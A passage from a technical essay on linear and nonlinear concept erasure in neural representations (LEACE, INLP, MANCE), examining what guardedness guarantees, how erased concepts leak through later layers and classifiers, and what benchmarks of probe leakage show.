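The number of rounds that iterative erasure takes depends on the coordinates of the representation, so 360 also can't be read as the number of dimensions that BERT uses for parts of speech. *Null It Out* had made a similar inference about gender, describing it as spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the dependence on coordinates in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They start with a representation in which a single number determines the concept, then mix the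 numbers reversibly, so that no information is lost. Deleting one direction still erases the concept, but the iterative method now needs two rounds instead of one. In simulations with large samples, the method stopped after one round in all 20 runs on the original coordinates, and took at least two rounds in all 20 runs for each of five mixtures.

In the two-number example, too, INLP needs two rounds on the original numbers but only one after whitening, because the weights of the least-squares probe then point along the difference between the group averages.

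### Equal scores do not mean equal decisions

As the four-point example showed, a linear rule with a threshold can still beat a constant guess when linear guardedness holds. This is easy to miss because *LEACE* also proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors. That term often means that a classifier accepts the same share of every group, but the paper's appendix uses it to mean that a linear predictor's real-valued output has the same average in every group.

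The four points satisfy the paper's definition but not the usual one. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 averages −1 in both classes. But it is positive for half of the inputs with Z = 1 and none of those with Z = 0, so a rule that answers "1" whenever the score is positive is right 75% of the time.

A probe can even reach this accuracy when its loss equals that of the best constant guess. Hinge loss is a convex loss used to train support vector machines. For a probe with score s, it is 1 − s when the true label is 1 and 1 + s when the label is 0, or zero if that would be negative. The score (x₁ + x₂)/4 − 0.3 gives losses of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.8 on the four points. Their average is 1, the lowest average a constant score can achieve, but the score has the correct sign on three of the four points.

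Outliers can make the gap much larger. Suppose 99% of one group have a score of 1 and the remaining 1% have a score of −99, while in the other group the signs are reversed. Both groups have an average score of zero, so a representation consisting of this score alone is linearly guarded. Yet a threshold at zero identifies the group correctly 99% of the time, and the AUROC is about 0.98. Without further assumptions about the data, linear guardedness therefore puts no useful limit on accuracy or AUROC. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC in general terms.

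In practice, people usually train probes to minimise log loss rather than to find such thresholds. He et al. point out that a linear probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss such as log loss gives every input in a guarded dataset the same score. The near-chance accuracies in the tests above show that probes trained this way failed, but they do not rule out an accurate threshold that such training would miss.

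Published descriptions don't always make this distinction. For example, Avitan and colleagues say that LEACE prevents any linear classifier from exceeding majority-class accuracy, which is more than the theorem guarantees.

### Averages from a sample

The guarantee is exact only for the sample used to compute the edit, because the edit uses group averages estimated from that sample. Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness for finite datasets in *Log-linear Guardedness* but left precise bounds to later research. The error on new data depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples, and He and colleagues give an approximate formula for this error.

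Suppose that n examples are available and that a share p of them have the concept. After whitening, each number has a variance of about 1. The estimated difference between the group averages is therefore off by a random error in each of the d dimensions, with a variance of 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p)). LEACE deletes the estimated direction rather than the true one. If the concept is strongly encoded, what remains of the true difference is roughly the error in the other d − 1 dimensions:

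$$\|\text{remaining difference}\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

For a concept that splits the data evenly, this squared difference is about four times the ratio of dimensions to examples. *Null It Out* used 255,710 training biographies. With that many examples and 768 dimensions, the squared difference is about 0.012. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a linear attacker who knew the leftover direction exactly would reach an AUROC of about 0.53 on new biographies. With only 5,000 training biographies, the squared difference would be about 0.6 and the AUROC about 0.7. Real attackers would do somewhat worse, because they have to learn the direction from their own data.

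Researchers on He's team measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". They fitted LEACE to one set of people, trained linear probes on a second set and tested them on a third. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 in every case. On new people, the average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. This agrees well with the approximation, which gives about 0.55 for an evenly split attribute when each fitting set has roughly 93,000 images, as it did here.

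These results also show why a common way of checking an eraser is uninformative. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will fail, however well the erasure works on new data. Testing the probe on new data is not enough, because a probe trained only on the fitting data gives a constant score there too. The probe needs to be trained on labelled examples that were not used to fit LEACE.

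A continuous concept allows a similar check, though for such concepts LEACE's guarantee covers only squared error. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of how large galaxies appear. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variation in this measure among held-out galaxies before the erasure, and a new probe trained afterward explained essentially none. How much this result reveals about sampling error depends on whether the new probe was trained on different galaxies from those the eraser was fitted to.

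Rare groups are harder to protect. When only 1% of the examples have the concept, the squared difference that remains is about 25 times as large as for an even split. He's team ran into this problem with the chest X-rays when they tried a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. For patients without a collapsed lung, the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a chest tube. On new images from this group, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.651.

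A hospital that only wants to protect a fixed set of labelled images can avoid this error by fitting the eraser to the same images it will release. When He et al. did this, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups. This does not help with future patients, for whom the only remedy is a larger sample.

A larger sample helps only if it resembles the data that people will later edit. Ravfogel's team state this assumption in *Null It Out* and add that it is hard to satisfy in practice. If the new biographies come from another website where men and women describe themselves differently, the group averages may differ by much more than the formula predicts, even if the edit was based on many biographies.

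## Does the protection survive later layers and classifiers?

People usually erase a concept from a representation to feed the result into something else, such as the later layers of the same model or a new classifier. If the edited representation X is independent of the concept Z, the protection survives any later processing that takes only X as input. The data-processing inequality guarantees that no function t(X) has more mutual information with Z than X does.

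$$I(t(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$$

V-information does not obey this inequality, so protection against a limited class of predictors can disappear one layer later.

### When a guarantee survives

The inequality holds for unlimited predictors because anyone who has X can compute t(X) and then do whatever an observer of t(X) would do. The same argument works for a limited class V if V contains the combined predictor. Write g∘t for the predictor that computes t(X) and then applies g. If g∘t is in V for every g in V, then for any loss L

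$$\inf_{g \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[L(g(t(X)), Z)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Z)\big]$$

because the left-hand side searches only some of the predictors on the right. If X guards Z against V, the right-hand side equals the loss of the best constant guess, so t(X) guards Z as well.

Linear predictors meet this condition when t is affine, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. If t is not affine, some linearly guarded data will leak group membership after t is applied. In that case, there are two points x and y and a mixture λx + (1 − λ)y that t does not send to the same mixture of t(x) and t(y). If everyone in one group is at the mixture point, and members of the other group are at x with probability λ and at y otherwise, the groups have the same average before t but different averages after it, so a linear probe on t(X) beats a constant guess.

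A single small neural network layer does this to the four points from earlier, where Z is 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign. Two units that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂) output (2, 0) at the point (1, 1), (0, 2) at (−1, −1), and (0, 0) at the other two points. The outputs add up to 2 when Z is 1 and to 0 when Z is 0, so a linear probe on them can predict Z perfectly.

A larger class does not necessarily solve the problem. For example, placing one small neural network after another makes a deeper network, which may lie outside the class that the guarantee covers. Xu and colleagues saw a related failure on three datasets common in fairness research, where features trained to hide an attribute from one family of neural networks still leaked it to other families. The class of all polynomial-time predictors does meet the condition for any polynomial-time t, because running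 one polynomial-time program after another still takes polynomial time.

Later layers can restore much of what a linear edit removes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on their outputs. Compared with probes on the unedited model, these lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy after an edit to any of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points after an edit to a later layer. INLP does not quite achieve linear guardedness, so some of the recovered information may have survived the edit in linear form. But when the experimenters hid each word from BERT and made it rely on context, erasing parts of speech at the second layer kept the accuracy of later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%.

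### Classifiers with two answers

Suppose a company erases gender from its representations of biographies, then trains a linear classifier on them to label each person "nurse" or "physician". In *Log-linear Guardedness*, Ravfogel and colleagues studied what someone who sees only the labels can learn about gender. The classifier's score is linear, but the condition above fails for ordinary linear predictors because turning the score into a label requires a threshold, which is not affine.

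The team solved this by changing the class. In their discretized family, V^δ, a predictor computes a linear score and then looks only at its sign. It gives probability δ to one value of Z if the score is positive and to the other value if it is not. With δ = 0.9, for instance, every guess has 90% confidence. For a two-valued concept and a two-valued label Ŷ, they prove that

$$I_{V^\delta}(X \to Z) < \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I_{V^\delta}(\hat{Y} \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

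The proof shows that the combined predictor stays in the class. A predictor in V^δ given only the label can predict "woman" for nurses and "man" for physicians, do the reverse, or make the same prediction for everyone. A predictor given X can do the same by using the profession classifier's score, flipping the sign of that score, or setting all the predictor's weights to zero.

The assumption in this theorem is much stronger than linear guardedness. For δ above one half, a predictor in V^δ that is right a share a of the time has an average log loss of −a log₂ δ − (1 − a) log₂(1 − δ). If m is the share of the more common value of Z, and a* is the highest accuracy that any linear rule with a threshold can reach, it follows that

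$$I_{V^\delta}(X \to Z) = (a^* - m)\,\log_2 \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This is zero only if no linear rule is more accurate than always guessing the majority class, which LEACE does not ensure. On the four points, the best linear rule is right 75% of the time. With δ = 0.9, that gives 0.25 × 3.17 ≈ 0.79 bits, although the ordinary linear V-information is zero. A two-way classifier can leak information about Z on this data. If it labels someone a nurse only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, then Z is 1 for everyone it labels a nurse and for only a third of the others.

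When the two values of Z are equally common, an exact guarantee against V^δ amounts to full independence. If no threshold on any weighted sum does better than chance, every weighted sum has the same distribution in both groups. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two groups then have the same joint distribution. The binary theorem in its exact form therefore assumes full independence, which linear methods were meant to make unnecessary.

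It is useful in practice when erasure is only approximate. Ravfogel's team also prove a version in terms of accuracy, for equally common values of Z. If no linear rule beats 50% by ε or more, then the share of women whom any two-way linear classifier labels "nurse" differs from the share of men by at most 2ε. If the gap were larger, the label would predict gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy. For example, if the best linear rule is right 52% of the time, the two shares differ by at most 4 percentage points, even if most real nurses are women. But ε has to be set by the best possible linear rule, and a trained probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on that rule's accuracy.

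### Classifiers with four answers

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear output layer does not guarantee that a language model's predictions will hide an erased concept. The layer's scores are linear and do hide the concept, but the model then turns them into probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear step that exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, had assumed that a linear classifier with any number of labels would be safe, which would have covered the output layer.

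Their counterexample has one cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane, with the same value of Z in opposite quadrants, just like the four points. Take a softmax classifier with four labels, whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants:

$$\alpha(1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,-1), \quad \alpha(1,-1)$$

At the point (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The first label therefore has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2α))², which is 78% for α = 1 and 99.5% for α = 3. The other points work the same way, so the predicted label identifies the quadrant. Z is 1 for the first and third labels and 0 for the other two, so a second linear classifier can recover Z from the predicted label if the label is encoded as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0.

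The team generalise this to any data that flat boundaries divide into regions, as long as every data point in a region has the same value of Z. Some softmax classifier then recovers as close to the full 1 bit as one likes, even if linear V-information is zero. This doesn't contradict the LEACE theorem because, as *LEACE* notes in a footnote, a softmax classifier with another classifier stacked on top is not linear. The two form a small neural network with one hidden unit per label.

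To test whether real representations leak in this way, Ravfogel's team compressed BERT's representations of the biographies to 256 numbers and used R-LACE to erase gender from them. Linear probes then beat the majority guess by less than two percentage points. The team also trained two-way classifiers for 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. On held-out biographies, these classifiers' labels carried far less information about gender than the unedited representations did. Two-way classifiers trained to reveal gender, rather than to predict professions, leaked somewhat more, but still less than the unedited representations.

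The protection failed when the classifiers had more labels. The team trained classifiers with between 2 and 64 labels solely to reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it perfectly. Someone who can choose the downstream labels can therefore defeat the edit with a model barely more complex than a linear one. The labels did not correspond to professions or anything else, so the experiment does not measure how much a classifier trained to predict 28 professions would reveal about gender.

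### What happened to the profession classifier

An honest profession classifier can also go on treating men and women differently, which is what many people want erasure to prevent. *LEACE* tests this with a measure from *Bias in Bios*, the gap in true positive rates. For each profession, this is the share of women in it whom the classifier identifies correctly, minus the same share for men. For the surgeons described at the start, the gap was −16.5 percentage points. Because the measure compares people with the same job, it does not penalise a classifier merely for labelling more women as nurses when more nurses are women. The paper combines the gaps for all professions by taking the root mean square:

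| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| On the original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| On the edited representations | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| On the edited representations, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before refitting, the edit reduced the gap and lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The refitted result is the relevant one for anyone who trains a new classifier on released representations.

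The LEACE theorem does not rule this out. LEACE makes the average of X the same for women and men overall, but the gap depends on how women and men in the same profession differ. Equalizing the overall averages can even conflict with reducing those differences. Suppose half of the people are women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. The first number in X is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second number is 1 for women and −1 for men.

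On the first number, women average 0.6 and men −0.6, purely because of their jobs. LEACE has to remove this difference too. It subtracts 0.6 from the first number for every woman, adds 0.6 for every man, and sets the second number to zero. Female nurses now average 0.4 and male nurses 1.6. The best linear profession classifier then identifies these shares of the nurses:

| Classifier's input | Female nurses | Male nurses |
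|---|---|---|
| Original X | 95% | 62% |
| First number of the original X only | 84% | 84% |
| X after LEACE | 66% | 95% |

The original classifier uses gender as a clue, so it misses many male nurses. Ignoring the second number would have completely closed the gap between male and female nurses, but LEACE reverses it.

The biographies are less extreme than this, and their gap shrank rather than reversing. But some conflict is unavoidable with two professions that have different shares of women. If women and men have equal averages within each profession, they can have equal averages overall only if the two professions also have the same average. Any linear classifier would then give both professions the same average score, so those averages couldn't be used to tell the professions apart. With 28 professions the conflict is milder, because only one weighted combination of the professions'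 averages has to be zero.

Measurements within professions support the same conclusion. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for gender within each profession in *Bias in Bios*. Most erasure methods still leaked a lot of gender information within professions, even though they had met a limit on linear leakage across the whole dataset.

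Switching to another eraser that deletes the same direction, such as mean projection, would not help with refitting, because a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either edit.

The choice of eraser matters more when the rest of the model stays as it was. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, edited the last layer of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured what influenced the odds that its next word would be "he" rather than "she". Some professions are male by stereotype, such as plumber, and others by definition, such as waiter as opposed to waitress. The team gave each profession a score for both. The table lists the factor by which the odds rose for each extra unit of score, so 1 means no effect:

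| Edit | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL, an orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE, here called SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits removed the influence of stereotypes and overshot slightly, but the orthogonal projection also destroyed much of the legitimate information. SPLINCE made the model more sensitive to definitions than it was before the edit. The last layer suits a linear edit because next-word scores are weighted sums of its numbers. An edit to an earlier layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches those scores.

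### Erasing at every layer

One response is to erase the concept again each time a layer could have rebuilt it. *LEACE* calls this procedure concept scrubbing:

1. Run a sample of labelled text up to the input of the first layer and fit a LEACE edit there.
2. Apply the edit, and run the first layer on the edited representations.
3. Fit a new edit to the input of the second layer, apply it, and continue in this way to the last layer.

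The order matters because each edit changes the representations at every later layer. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies the procedure to speech recognition, explains that edits fitted separately to the unedited model could therefore miss part of the concept. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it damages so much other information at each layer that the model produces gibberish.

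Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. They took two families of models, LLaMA from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which a separate program had tagged. They then measured the models' log loss on another 4.2 million tokens, in bits per byte of text. For comparison, they also deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and repeated the scrubbing with SAL:

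| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

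The last column is the loss of a predictor that knows how common each token is but ignores the context.

Scrubbing more than doubled the loss of every model, while random erasure barely changed it. This is good evidence that the models rely on the directions that carry parts of speech. It is harder to tell how much they rely on parts of speech themselves, because the random control removes the same number of dimensions but not necessarily the same amount of variation, and the directions for parts of speech may carry other useful information too. SAL hides the concept from linear probes as completely as LEACE does, but the models' losses are higher throughout with SAL, so some of the measured effect comes from the eraser. Belrose's team conclude that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the role of parts of speech.

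LEACE may lead to an overestimate as well. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. That predictor doesn't use parts of speech in the context, so losing that knowledge need not make a model predict worse than it does. A likely explanation is that the later layers malfunction because the edited representations are unlike any they received in training.

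After *Amnesic Probing* erased part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, the model's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell by 74 percentage points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners such as "the", but by only 9 for nouns. At 12,700 positions that held a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure. General damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although the experiment used INLP, which removes a good deal besides the concept.

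Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with smaller edits. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and before any edit it was right 94.1% of the time. Erasing detailed part-of-speech tags with LEACE cut this to 71.0%, while deleting as many random directions left it at 94.0%. With INLP, accuracy fell further after random deletions (to 4.9%) than after erasing the tags (to 14.6%), so we can learn little about parts of speech from that drop. When they supplied the correct tags alongside the LEACE-edited representations, accuracy rose to 96.8%, which suggests that the edit had left most of the other information needed for the task intact.

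A negative result from scrubbing would be harder to interpret, because a model whose behaviour did not change after a concept such as gender was scrubbed might still be using that concept. *LEACE* argues that a model cannot use a concept that no predictor in V can extract, provided V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors are far less expressive than a language model. No linear predictor can extract the concept from a layer's input, but the layer is nonlinear, so it can reconstruct the concept and use it before the next edit. The published algorithm makes no edit after the last layer. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses scrubbing to test whether translation and semantic parsing models depend on syntax, and the same limit applies.

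Belrose's team suggest erasing a concept while a model is being trained, so that the model never learns to rely on it. They leave open whether this would work. Training rewards a model for using any helpful information available to it, so it might learn to encode the concept in a purely nonlinear way, which linear edits would not remove.

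## How much can nonlinear probes still recover?

Linear guardedness does not limit how much a nonlinear probe can recover, so researchers have to measure it. They edit the representations, train a new nonlinear probe on them, and compare its accuracy on held-out examples with the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

The reason for training a new probe comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, using dialect as a stand-in for race. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the first network's representations, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, with chance at 50%. But a new classifier of the same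 design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. At each step, the first network only had to make the adversary fail with its current weights, which is much easier than making it fail with every possible set of weights.

Gender and age leaked in the same way. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight in training, and used several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but nothing they tried stopped the leakage completely.

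### The MANCE benchmark

Avitan and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind to test MANCE, their own nonlinear eraser. The text half covers 39 settings, pairing 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters with three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in *Bias in Bios*, and whether a chatbot's response is safe. All representations come from the middle layer. For each setting, the team fitted the erasers on 7,200 examples and tested a new two-layer probe on 2,400 others.

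To rule out edits that simply destroy the representation, each setting also has a control concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession in the biographies. An edit counts only if accuracy on the control concept falls by no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of five percentage points, the results were:

| Method | Average leakage (points) | Settings within the limit | Settings at chance |
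|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 39 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE, then covariance matching | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 1.8 | 39 | 24 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 0.7 | 39 | 29 |
| LEACE, covariance matching, then MANCE | 0.0 | 38 | 34 |

"At chance" means within half a point of the accuracy from always guessing the majority class. IGBP and Obliviator are earlier nonlinear erasers. The last row shows the team's full method, MANCE++.

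The averages hide large differences between the concepts. The next table gives the new probe's average accuracy over the 13 models:

| Concept | Majority guess | LEACE | LEACE, then covariance matching | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Avitan and colleagues' claim that linear methods already solve sycophancy is true of INLP but not of LEACE alone. INLP brought probe accuracy within a point of chance on at least nine of the 13 models, probably because it deletes many more directions than LEACE and removes nonlinear traces with them. On Mistral 7B, a probe could still identify sycophancy 92.0% of the time after LEACE, compared with 55.1% for always guessing the majority class.

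Safety leaks slightly more than gender after LEACE, but gender is harder for the nonlinear methods to remove, probably because it correlates with profession in the biographies. With the five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance for gender on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator on none. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on only three.

The image half of the benchmark uses representations of CelebA photographs from OpenAI's image model CLIP. The team erased each of 40 facial attributes twice, once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated. LEACE left an average of 6.4 points of leakage and reached chance on 16 attributes. MANCE++ reached chance on 39 of the 40 with the least correlated controls and a three-point limit. With the most correlated controls, it stayed within the limit on 34 attributes and reached chance on 28.

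The lower leakage in images may be partly due to how the team measured it. Suppose 2% of the people in a set of photographs are bald, and a probe can narrow them down to a tenth of the photographs. Each person in that tenth still has only a 20% chance of being bald, so the probe is most accurate when it predicts "not bald" for everyone. This gives the same accuracy as always guessing the majority class, so the measured leakage is zero even though the probe has recovered a good deal of information about who is bald.

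### How MANCE edits a representation

MANCE relies on the hypothesis that representations of real inputs lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, moving a representation along this surface should damage other concepts less than moving it off the surface. The method repeats the following steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the concept from the current representations. To save time, MANCE does this only every eighth round.
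2. For each representation x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and the main directions in which these neighbours vary. These directions approximate the surface near x.
3. Find the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest at x, and keep only the part that lies along the surface. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, then scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
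4. Reduce the component of x along u.

The last step replaces x with

$$x' = x - \lambda \langle x, u\rangle u, \qquad \lambda = \min\left(64,\ \frac{0.1\, r}{|\langle x, u\rangle|}\right)$$

where r is the average distance from x to its neighbours. No representation therefore moves by more than a tenth of that distance in one round. Training a new probe at intervals matters because, once an edit has hidden the easiest signal, a new probe may find another.

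MANCE++ first removes what simple formulas can. It applies LEACE, then covariance matching, which deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. In the earlier four-point example, the groups' averages are already equal, but the points with Z = 1 lie on one diagonal and those with Z = 0 on the other. Deleting one diagonal would not hide Z, because one group would collapse to zero while the other stayed away from it. Deleting both hides Z completely but also erases the entire two-number representation. A representation of several thousand numbers usually loses much less when two directions are deleted.

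Covariance matching removed almost all the sycophancy leakage that remained after LEACE, so that leakage came mostly from a difference in spread along two directions. Gender still leaked 14.8 points after covariance matching, so the remaining information about gender must take a more complicated form or extend over more directions.

MANCE can also be applied after other erasers. With the one-point limit, it reduced average leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 after IGBP. However, Avitan and colleagues needed about eight minutes to edit one set of representations with MANCE on a fast graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

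To test the hypothesis about the surface, they also ran a version of MANCE++ that could move representations in any direction. With the five-point limit, it left 10.0 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 32 settings. This supports the hypothesis, but the unconstrained version also used the same step size for every representation, whereas MANCE++ adjusts it to the distance between neighbours. Some of the damage may therefore come from steps that were too long.

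### Why near-zero leakage is not a guarantee

The 0.0 in the table comes from one probe design, with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. MANCE trains against a probe with 512 hidden units and 800 training steps, so the final test is easier to pass than the one used during training.

The test probe also sometimes fails to find information that is present. Five of LEACE's results are at chance, four for sycophancy and one for gender, on the model Gemma-3-12B. For gender, the probe did no better than always guessing the majority class, which gives 53.9% accuracy. But after covariance matching had deleted further directions from the same representations, a new probe reached 60.6%. With 2,400 test examples, this gap of 6.7 points is too large to be sampling error. A neural network can reproduce the deletion in its first layer, so the first probe must have missed information it could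 have found.

Such failures matter more for iterative methods than for LEACE. Avitan's team measured leakage after every round and reported the round with the lowest leakage within the limit, using the same test examples to choose the round and report the result. If one probe in 39 fails, as on Gemma-3-12B, and failures are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one failure in 60 rounds. The published figures don't show how many of the results at chance a better-trained probe would overturn.

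These problems mostly make leakage look smaller than it is. A probe that succeeds on held-out examples proves that the information is there, so LEACE's 18.6 points are, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on what nonlinear probes can recover. MANCE's 0.0 is not an upper bound, because a probe can fail even when the information is there.

Averages can also mislead because they include only the settings in which a method stayed within the damage limit. A method that exceeds the limit in the hard settings can therefore look better than one that stays within it. With the one-point limit, the version of MANCE++ without covariance matching stayed within the limit in more settings than the full version (38 versus 33) and also averaged less leakage (1.4 points versus 1.6).

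The paper gives two conflicting counts of Obliviator's coverage. In one table, it stays within the limit on damage to the control concepts in only 13 to 19 of the 39 text settings, with no leakage in any of them, and the accompanying text says that it did too much damage in the other settings. In another table, it stays within the limit in all 39, with average leakage between 2.7 and 4.3 points. The second count matches both the setting-by-setting results and the paper's definition of coverage. Obliviator's weakness on text was therefore leakage, especially of gender, rather than damage to the control concepts. On images, it often exceeded the limit. With the most correlated controls and a three-point limit, it stayed within the limit on only 15 of 40 attributes.

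### A recoverable concept may not be a used one

A successful probe shows that a concept can be recovered from a representation, but not that the model uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that researchers often treat these as one claim. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires changing the representation and checking whether the model's output changes accordingly.

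Even a linear probe can detect information that a model has largely stopped using. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained DINOv2, an image model from Meta, to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training images appeared over land and every water bird over water, so the model could classify them from the background alone. After ordinary training, it was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. The team then penalised the model whenever the background direction in its last layer influenced its answer. This raised the figure to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With three of the penalties, the original linear probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, although the model had largely stopped relying on it.

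A nonlinear probe's success is also hard to interpret, because the probe may compute the answer itself. A large enough network can identify a bird's species from the raw pixels of a photograph, but that doesn't show that the pixels encode species in a form a simple classifier could use. Similarly, a probe that recovers gender after LEACE may have inferred it from other clues in the biography when the language model never did.

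Changing a representation does not settle what an analyst can recover from it if the analyst may interpret it with any nonlinear function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The analyst fits a reversible function that translates the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable with its value from another input, translates back, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a function that produces a perfect match. In experiments, they achieved a 100% match on a grammatical task using language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The result does not arise if the function has to be linear.

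Nonlinear traces can still matter because a model's later layers can decode them. Fel and colleagues tried something close to Belrose's idea of erasing a concept during training, applying LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2 while training the whole network on the bird images. At that layer, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. LEACE had made the average representations of land and water backgrounds equal, but the two groups still varied in different directions, and the later layers turned this difference into one that a linear probe could detect. Because the model did this decoding, the probe's own computing power can't explain the recovery.

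### Do models encode concepts linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode each concept along a single direction and use only what they encode in this way. If this were true, nonlinear leakage would matter much less to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak one, which covers only some of them. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample could be one of the features it does not cover.

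There is a lot of evidence that particular concepts are encoded linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties that a single direction predicts, and notes that moving a representation along such a direction reliably changes the model's behaviour. Networks may encode concepts this way because they consist largely of affine steps, which can easily read and write directions. Limited capacity need not prevent linear encoding either, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The paper also finds that nonlinear decoding can do better still.

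There is also good evidence against the strong version, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* calls "almost certainly false" for typical language models. Lee's survey lists several models that arrange days of the week or months of the year in a circle, or numbers in a spiral. An older kind of network encodes a word's position in a sequence as one of several concentric layers.

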